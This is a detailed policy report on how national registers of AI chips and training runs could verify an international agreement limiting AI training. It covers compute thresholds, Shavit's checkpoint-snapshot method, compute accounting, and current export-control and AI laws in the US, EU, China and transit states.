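Chipmakers worry about control, and Nvidia says that any location check would be the customer's choice and that its software is not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. A landmark can measure a delay without being able to disable the chip. But buyers have some reason to be suspicious, because IAPS also discusses chips that would slow down or stop working if nobody could verify their location. An agreement could reassure them by allowing the measurement and prohibiting remote shutdown.

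Voluntary checks would do little for a registry, because an owner who had secretly moved chips would decline them. The authority would probably have to make regular replies a condition of registration, and arrange physical inspections of chips that cannot reply.

Buyers may also fear that location checks would expose trade secrets or allow surveillance. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take this risk seriously in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a partial solution: the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, works out its own position, and proves only that it is in a permitted area. This would protect an owner from a foreign chipmaker or government. It would matter less with the national authority, whose registry already lists the data centre's address.

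Another commercial objection is that customers might switch to chips without location checks. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that American companies could sell more chips abroad, because officials who can detect smuggling need not restrict exports so broadly. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument but add that governments might demand extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls. Under an international agreement, companies would be less likely to lose customers if every member imposed the same requirement on the chips made or used in its territory.

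## How a register of training runs works

Entries for training runs are harder to check than entries for chips, because a finished run leaves only a file of weights and whatever records the developer kept.

### What an entry contains

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training. They also promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what companies could share before a run starts, including the start and end dates, the expected computation, the training data, the location and owner of the cluster, the capabilities the developer expects, and who will test the model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also recommends that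 developers tell governments about the model's architecture and training objectives, such as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

An international agreement would need two more items. The chips' serial numbers would link each run to the chip registry. The name of any parent model would tell inspectors whether the run started from scratch or from weights that already existed. The entry for an invented run might look like this:

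| Item | Before the run | After the run | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company A, with a named official | Unchanged | Company register |
| Site and owner | Hall 3, owned by Company B | Unchanged | Chip registry |
| Chips | 10,000 H100s, by serial number | 120 replaced | Chip registry and repair reports |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | Unchanged | Electricity meters |
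| Computation | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips and dates; size of model and dataset |
| Parent model | None | None | The weights at the start |
| Data | 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text and code | Unchanged | Samples of the data |
| Purpose | General-purpose language model | Unchanged | Training code |
| Capability | Expected test scores | Actual test scores | Independent tests |

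Belfield points out that several of these items should be consistent with each other. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the amount of data and computation used to train it. If the reported duration, computation, dataset and expected capability are out of proportion, the government has a reason to ask questions. But the developer supplies all four figures, and a careful one could falsify them consistently. The check is much stronger when the authority can also compare them with figures from another source, such as electricity meters.

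The paperwork should not be a great burden. Belfield notes that a company planning an expensive run already knows when, where and how it will train the model. Companies may object more strongly to revealing the dates and the amount of computation, since competitors could use them to work out their release plans and costs.

### Before, during or after the run

Advance notice gives a government time to arrange tests and protect the cluster from spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests starting with notice alone and adding duties as models become more dangerous. A company might later have to submit a structured argument that its run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval, as some biological experiments and rocket launches already require. Scher and colleagues would require approval from the start for runs monitored under their draft treaty.

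Advance notice also lets inspectors visit while the run is in progress. A developer who reports only afterwards can write the entry to match what inspectors have already found.

Training runs don't always follow their plans, so the authority could require an update whenever a run exceeds its planned computation by a set margin, moves to other chips or produces unexpected capabilities. Belfield wants companies to explain how they will watch for such capabilities during training, because nobody can predict them perfectly. The authority should also require a closing entry for any run the developer abandons, because that run used chip time and its partly trained weights may still exist.

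*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register models instead of training runs, before releasing them to the public. By then, developers know how much computation they used and how the model performed in tests. Earlier registration would be less accurate and would burden developers with entries for models they never release, such as some versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

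For an international agreement, unreleased models may be the most important to record. A government that broke the agreement could train a model for its own armed forces or researchers and never announce it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals its weights, and think governments should eventually monitor development too. They chose the later date because earlier oversight would demand much more from governments and companies. Enforcement under their proposal also depends partly on release, because business customers would have to check that a developer had registered its model, and a model used only internally has no such customers.

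A model registry could still help check the run register. If a company released a model large enough to need a run entry and the authority found no entry for it, someone would have failed to report the training run.

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers review their entries twice a year, and they consider quarterly updates too burdensome. Either interval is too long for training runs. The 90-day run in the table could start and finish between two half-yearly reports, and the same cluster could complete a smaller but forbidden run in a few days. The start and end of each run should therefore trigger a report.

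### Calculating the size of a run

The authority can calculate a run's size from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve on the training itself. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run in the table therefore comes to

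10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so it passes 10²⁴ FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

The authority can also estimate the run's size from the model's parameter count and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token of training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 400 billion × 13 trillion, which is also about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer had declared only 6.5 trillion tokens, the estimate would be half as large, and the authority would want to know what the chips were used for during the other 45 days.

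### Where to set the threshold

A threshold can trigger a report, an approval or a ban. The proposed figures differ by a factor of 100,000:

| Threshold | Effect | Time on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Registration before release, for models in high-risk fields such as biology (McKernon and colleagues) | 7 hours |
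| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Registration before release, for other models (McKernon and colleagues) | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban in some other proposals | 7.9 years |

Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Their ban would already cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. McKernon and colleagues instead wanted to leave out every model released before 2024 and include the next generation.

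Low thresholds would produce many entries. The cluster in the example could pass 10²² FLOP 34 times a day, so a company running short experiments might need thousands of approvals a year. Minor versions of a model raise a similar problem. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group these into families and file a full new entry only when a version exceeded by about 20 per cent the family's previous maximum in size, data, computation or a dangerous capability. An authority could likewise approve a series of experiments together, with a limit on their combined computation.

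Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less effective. If they keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip production, and perhaps on costly experiments with algorithms, could give governments more time but would be expensive.

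Reinforcement learning can take a model past the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP even if no single training run reaches it. For example, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and later use another 3 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴. The authority can notice this only if it adds the parent model's computation to that of each later run. It must also decide what to count, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights. If the rules leave out the computation for those attempts, much of the computation used in training could not count toward the limit.

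A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. A register of training runs would not include this computation, however many chips it used, because it is not training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on the first stage of training but accepts that later agreements may have to cover reinforcement learning and inference. An authority could prepare for this by recording test scores next to the FLOP figure. The scores would provide evidence if models below the threshold began to match those the agreement was written to prevent.

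Finally, the threshold has to apply to the whole run, because developers can spread training over several data centres. If three sites each contribute 4 × 10²³ FLOP, the run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP but no single site does. Each site should therefore report its share under a common run number so that the authority can add the shares up, although an operator who wanted to hide the run would leave the number out.

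### Logs and transcripts

An operator can report what its chips did in more or less detail. The simpler kind of record is a log of workloads, like the chip-use registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An entry might record that 10,000 chips trained a certain model from 1 March to 29 May. Such a log takes little work to keep and contains few secrets, but it is easy to falsify.

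A training transcript contains enough information for someone else to repeat the run. It includes the training data in the order the developer used it, the training settings, the random numbers used at the start, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A transcript is therefore much harder to fake than a log. It also contains many trade secrets and is very large, since a single checkpoint may take up terabytes.

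A developer could keep the transcript of a training run and give the authority only a hash of it, a short code calculated from the full file. Any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the developer could not rewrite the transcript later without detection. The national register could then consist of logs and hashes, and inspectors would ask for transcripts only for the runs they chose to check.

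### Shavit's method

Shavit designed a way to connect a transcript to the chips that carried out the run. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses the work and saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only part of it. The developer stores the snapshot, while the chip keeps its hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
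2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run and reports its hash.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the chip registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run that led to it.
5. The inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the first of each pair, they repeat the training with the recorded data and see whether they arrive at the second. The results need only be close, because small variations in the hardware prevent an exact match.
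6. If the transcript passes, the inspectors use it to check the run against the rules, for example by adding up the computation or testing the final model.

The last two steps take place in a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have approved and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspectors learn whether the run passed, but they don't see the data or the weights.

Repeating only small parts of a run reduces the compute needed to check it. If the developer of the 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP model had divided its run into 1,000 equal segments, checking ten of them would take 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in about nine days.

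The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the run and the number of chips that could have taken part. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once in ten days, and that inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Some of his results are:

| Size of run | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
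|---|---:|---:|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

If these sizes are the legal limits, the figures apply to runs at least twice as large, because a snapshot from the first half of a run twice the limit would come from a run that was still legal.

Small runs are hard to catch because they need few chips. About 390 H100s at full speed can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and inspectors would have to pick at least one of those chips to detect the run. By Shavit's method, enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP across the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would take about 1.5 million chip inspections a year. He expects an inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take up to 1,500 inspectors, more than five times the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Enforcing a limit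 of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 15 inspectors.

A serious unsolved problem with the method is that nobody has proved that a developer cannot forge a transcript. Shavit adapted the repeat-training step from "proof of learning", a technique for showing who trained a model, and researchers have already found ways to fool the original version. Forgery is harder to rule out in his method, because a state that wants to hide a run has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training.

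Baker and colleagues describe one such trick, in which a developer joins the records of different runs and presents them as one, so that only the join is false. If the join affects one segment in 1,000, inspectors who repeat ten segments have a 1 per cent chance of choosing it. They would do better to run a test that needs little computation on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. Inspectors can also require the developer to start from verifiably random weights, put the data in a verifiably random order, or show that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have tested these defences in only a limited number of experiments.

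Shavit suggests that developers could commit to their data and settings before training. This would make it hard to prepare a false transcript, because they would not yet know what weights the chips would record. The method works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run, so inspectors cannot require developers to commit to that data or its order beforehand. As developers use more of their computation for reinforcement learning, these commitments will protect a smaller part of each run.

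Shavit also found no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other heavy computation, such as modelling the climate. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from the snapshots. Many older chips also lack the security features that snapshots need. Inspectors therefore need another way to account for time on chips that the snapshots do not cover.

### Balancing the chips against the runs

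Compute accounting connects the two registers. For each cluster, the time available on the registered chips should equal the time spent on declared uses plus the time the chips were idle.

The calculation is difficult because nobody can measure a chip's useful output directly. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. They describe three workarounds. Inspectors can count the hours that the chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. They can estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. Or they can compare the pattern of power use over time with what the declared work should produce.

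With the first approach, the inspector converts each declared job into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

An H100 has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Here is a ledger for another invented site with 10,000 H100s over 90 days, in which the inspector assumes 50 per cent utilisation for training and 30 per cent for inference:

| Item | Chip-hours |
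|---|---:|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours) | 21,600,000 |
| Idle or under repair, according to the meters | −1,100,000 |
| Active time to explain | 20,500,000 |
| Training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | −10,000,000 |
| Inference, 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | −5,000,000 |
| Weather simulation | −3,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 2,500,000 |

The unexplained time is about an eighth of the active total. At 50 per cent utilisation, it would be enough for a secret run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the limit in the draft treaty.

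The owner may still be innocent, because an inefficient training run could explain the gap. At only 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have taken 12.5 million chip-hours instead of 10 million, leaving no hours unaccounted for. The ledger alone cannot show whether the owner used its chips inefficiently or hid some of their use. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to assume high utilisation, so that a cheat cannot gain hidden capacity by working more efficiently than expected. To avoid accusing honest owners, inspectors would use the best utilisation achievable in practice and could help owners to reach it. The pattern of power use might also distinguish inefficiency from cheating.

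Repeated operations also complicate inspectors' estimates of computation from electricity use. During training, a chip often recalculates an intermediate result because fetching it from memory would be slower. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOP, which count each necessary operation once, from hardware FLOP, which also count the repeats. Suppose the power readings imply 4 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP and the owner declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ model FLOP. The owner might say that the other 10²⁵ were repeats, which could well be true, but they could also come from a hidden second run.

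Baker and colleagues propose limiting the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. If the limit were 1.2, the owner could attribute up to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to the declared run and would have to account for the remaining 4 × 10²⁴ in some other way. With a limit of 1, owners could no longer attribute any extra operations to repeats, but they would have to stop repeating operations in training, which would make it substantially less efficient. A limit of 1 would suit inference well because inference normally involves no repeats.

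Owners could also overstate the work on the declared side of the ledger. They might claim to have run the same job several times, which inspectors can look for by comparing submissions. They might also submit code full of pointless operations that the chips never carried out, which Baker and colleagues consider harder to detect. For work unrelated to AI, such as the weather simulation, inspectors can often repeat part of the job, as they would for training. If they can't, the owner could move the job to ordinary processors, where it would no longer appear in the ledger.

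How accurate the ledger must be depends on the training limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours, which is 3.2 per cent of the capacity of 10,000 chips over 90 days, or 0.32 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues report that throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3, which is several times the run's share of the larger site's capacity. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 32 per cent of that capacity and would be difficult to hide even in a rough ledger. Compute accounting is therefore much more promising for agreements that limit only the largest runs, and Baker and colleagues designed it for work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

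The authority could make the ledger easier to balance by reducing the number of chips that can train large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes putting chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. After checking the cables, inspectors could count those chips as unable to join a large run, without seeing any code. The chips could still generate practice attempts for a model being trained elsewhere by reinforcement learning, so the operator would have to declare who received their output.

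## What existing laws already record

Governments already collect some of what the two registers would contain, but for other purposes, such as controlling exports, overseeing AI developers or saving energy. These records are useful to an inspector only if they identify chips, their owners, their locations, or the training runs and other work the chips are used for. Their usefulness also depends on who holds the data and whether an official may check it on site.

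### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required reports on clusters and training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to report any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reports had to cover who held the weights, how the company protected them and how the model performed in safety tests.

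Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its location and total computing power, but not the individual chips. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, or about 101,000 H100s. A data centre with 50,000 H100s would have been exempt. At half its peak speed, however, it could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 47 days, and the developer would have had to report that run.

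The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which allowed the president to demand reports and inspect a company's records and premises. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. He could do so alone because Congress had never written the reporting duty into law. Other parties to an agreement would probably want a member's registers to have a firmer legal basis.

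### What an H200 licence application contains

The federal government now gets most of its information about where AI chips are from export controls. A licence covers particular sales, so BIS receives information only when somebody applies for one. The H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026), which covers Nvidia's chip of that name and has been in force since 15 January 2026, shows how much information an application can provide.

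BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse to license such chips for China and Macau. It now considers each application individually if the chip scores below 21,000 on the speed-times-bits measure, on which an H100 scores 15,824. There is also a limit on memory speed. The applicant must provide:

- the chip's specifications, and how many units of that model have gone to commercial customers in the United States;
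- evidence that the computing power of that model sent to China and Macau will be at most half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking its own customers;
- the intended remote users who are in China or seven other listed places, or whose parent company is;
- the name of an independent American laboratory that will test every shipment.

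The list does not include serial numbers. The laboratory checks that the chips perform as described, and may test a sample from each batch. Since the chips have to pass through an American laboratory anyway, BIS could probably have every serial number scanned there at little extra cost.

If the buyer rents out its computing power, the applicant must also verify that the buyer will not, without permission, give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips. BIS therefore learns who is supposed to use the chips and receive the resulting models, but not which training runs took place or how large they were.

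BIS reserves the right to confirm an applicant's statements by any method it considers appropriate. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that it can confirm much inside China, because buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can conceal the real user, and American officials have little leverage there. They cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence.

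### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can avoid import restrictions by renting chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, mainly targets this practice. It requires licences for certain uses and destinations, whereas a draft described in news reports in March 2026 would have required them for chip exports worldwide. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the bureau had never enforced.

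The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will give restricted companies access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million. One H100 scores 15,824, so this equals about 758 H100s, which at half speed would take a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 85 years to reach 10²⁷.

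An operator may need a licence long after the chips arrive. If a data centre begins to rent chips to restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even if the chips have not moved. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A chip registry could likewise require a new entry when a chip's use changes, as well as when it is sold.

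Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also requires a licence when somebody uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. A supplier therefore has to ask whom a model is for, which even a detailed hardware record would not show. But the rule does not create a general duty to report training runs.

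Much of the resulting information stays with private companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. An inspector would have to collect these records from many exporters, who might have recorded the same customer differently.

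The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. Suppliers using this exception must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale. These reports could be a useful starting point for a registry, because American cloud companies probably own many of the chips in those countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

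A data centre that serves only European customers may never have to report how they use its chips, and one with restricted customers can stay below the threshold. For example, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected data centres that have no other restricted customers. Each data centre would provide a score of about 11.1 million, so neither would need a licence under this part of the rule, although the company would have access to 1,400 chips. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole, so it would not combine the two independent contracts.

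Several experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought that if a company could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to compare activity across many accounts, including those of universities and start-ups with nothing to hide.

The rule also covers chip factories and packaging plants, tightening a presumption that the advanced chips they handle are controlled data-centre chips. Holland & Knight explain that plants need a licence to transfer certain chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Plants therefore have to establish who designed a chip before it reaches any data centre. BIS could build on this check to count chips at production, but the check does not itself record each chip.

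The legal basis of the remote-access controls is uncertain. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority, by 369 to 22 in January 2026. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule without it.

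Data centres that already provide restricted companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Their applications should give BIS its first systematic view of this part of the rental market, though that view will not include operators that ignore the deadline. BIS may still change the rule after the comment period ends in January.

### The Chip Security Act

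American law could soon provide for something much closer to a chip registry. The *Chip Security Act*, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of controlled chips and servers, including each product's location and current end-user. The department could require licence holders to supply this information and could itself verify the ownership and location of exported products.

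The bill would require licence holders to report promptly if they learned that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Exported products would also need location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

Even in that version the record was optional, because the wording was that the department "may" keep it. Like the CNAS schemes, the bill also leaves out chips that never go abroad, so the United States would know more about the chips its companies have in Malaysia than about the ones they have at home.

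Later drafts gave the department more choice about how to check the chips. A July 2025 text from the House Rules Committee would allow periodic audits or inventories at the end-user's site. It would also let American companies certify that all their chips are accounted for, provided they keep continuous and secure control of them. Such a certificate could be worth little unless somebody checked it against the chips in the racks.

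The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that this version calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, since an owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the inspection. The March version also allows a year for the first security requirements, twice as long as the original.

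By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland reports that the measure would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If Congress gives companies that choice, the records may be hard to combine, because tracking shows where a chip is, while an inventory may list only what a site contains.

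Eastland reports that Nvidia will require its "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, although the law does not yet require this. The software can track chip locations for American government audits. This would make the records less dependent on customers' goodwill, but they would cover only Nvidia's chips and only some of its customers.

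### State laws on AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have begun training one that they intend to take past that threshold. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Developers must publish information about a new model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a powerful model that the public has never seen. But the law doesn't require developers to register each training run or tell the state which chips they used.

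Developer registration under New York's RAISE Act begins in November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A national authority could use the list of registered developers to decide whom to question about training runs, but the list would not help it find a company that had failed to register. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Auditors examining a developer's safety practices could also compare its reported computation with cluster logs if the state made this part of their task.

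### Two European records

The European Union has the broadest notification duty for large models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, so the notice may be due before the run has finished.

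A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not require notification, although it would be nine times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Providers must also keep technical documents that describe the model's intended tasks, training data, computation, training time and energy consumption. The Commission's AI Office can ask for these documents, which contain much of what a training-run register would record. The documents do not have to list the chips by serial number, and open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are largely exempt.

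Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model through technical access or its source code, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let it check a developer's claims about a model, but evaluating a model will not reveal a second cluster in another building.

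The EU AI Act is a product law, which limits its value for an international agreement. It excludes AI for military, defence or national security purposes, and its duties for general-purpose models apply only once a provider places a model on the European market. A government could therefore train a secret military model without notifying the European Commission.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive separately requires data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report each year to a European database. The reports identify the owner, operator and municipality, and include floor area, electricity and water use, and measures of server and storage capacity. The public sees only combined figures. Data centres used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt.

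Five hundred kilowatts would power roughly 290 chips, at 1.74 kilowatts for each 1,000-watt chip and its supporting electronics. The directive covers sites this small, which use about one-twentieth of the 10 megawatts at which public satellite searches become fairly reliable. An authority could use the database to decide which buildings to visit, but would still have to find out whether they contained AI chips or ordinary servers. It also could not easily match a building to a training run, because the energy reports and the AI Act's model documents have no common identifier.

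### China's filings and its plan for computing power

China's main registers of AI cover services offered to the public. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. They submit the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend security assessments and algorithm filing to generative services that could have the same influence.

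Neither set of rules has a computation threshold, so a small model behind a popular chatbot may need a filing, while a much larger one that a laboratory keeps for its own research does not. A provider under inspection must explain to officials the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. Officials could extend these questions to chips and computation without creating a new regulator.

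China is also building a national system to connect computing resources, so that users can find spare capacity and move work between data centres. In May 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published an action plan that calls for common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, and for public computing power to be broadly connected nationwide by 2028.

The plan identifies pools of computing power rather than individual chips, and operators that offer no capacity to outsiders have less reason to take part. But the plan could give China technical experience that other countries lack. If data centres describe their capacity in a common format, the government could later require private and military sites to use that format too.

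### States through which chips pass

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports, tranships or moves high-performance American AI chips through the country to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance and obtain a permit. This requirement, under the Strategic Trade Act, applies even to chips that are not on Malaysia's ordinary control list. It creates a record when chips leave the country, but not when they arrive and stay in a Malaysian data centre.

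Malaysia may soon close that gap. In November 2026, its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures could usefully be checked against each other. If a site imported 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 2,000, its operator would have to explain where the rest were. The minister's announcement does not show that the requirement is in force yet. The November rule gives Malaysia a strong reason to act, because the United States has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

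Singapore requires permits for the export, transhipment and transit of goods on its strategic control list. The list largely follows multilateral agreements, so an AI chip restricted by the United States is not automatically added to it. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

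Taiwan requires export permits for strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025, it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers that exporters need special permission to supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so it could contribute more to a registry than any other transit state. However, its permits record only exports, and a registry would also need production records from the factories.

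American officials sometimes check chips in these countries themselves. Morrison Foerster describes a California company, ALX Solutions, whose owners allegedly sent chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The company failed a BIS check in Singapore that exposed a discrepancy in its shipments. Officials cannot use such checks to count the chips of owners they have no reason to suspect.

### Registers of cryptocurrency-mining machines

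Russia and Kazakhstan have tried to register cryptocurrency-mining machines, which resemble AI chips in that they use a lot of electricity, are easy to resell and can earn money for an owner who hides them.

Since November 2024, Russia has required companies and sole traders that mine cryptocurrency to join a register kept by the Federal Tax Service. Private individuals do not have to register if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month for mining. That is enough electricity to run two or three typical mining machines continuously, or about five AI chips with their supporting equipment.

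In June 2025, Russia's deputy finance minister, Ivan Chebeskov, estimated that only about 30 per cent of miners had registered. The estimate counts miners, not machines, so registered miners could hold much more than 30 per cent of the computing power if they include a few large companies. The following month, apparently because self-registration was not enough, the energy ministry announced a separate register of mining equipment. Regional authorities could use it to find illegal miners.

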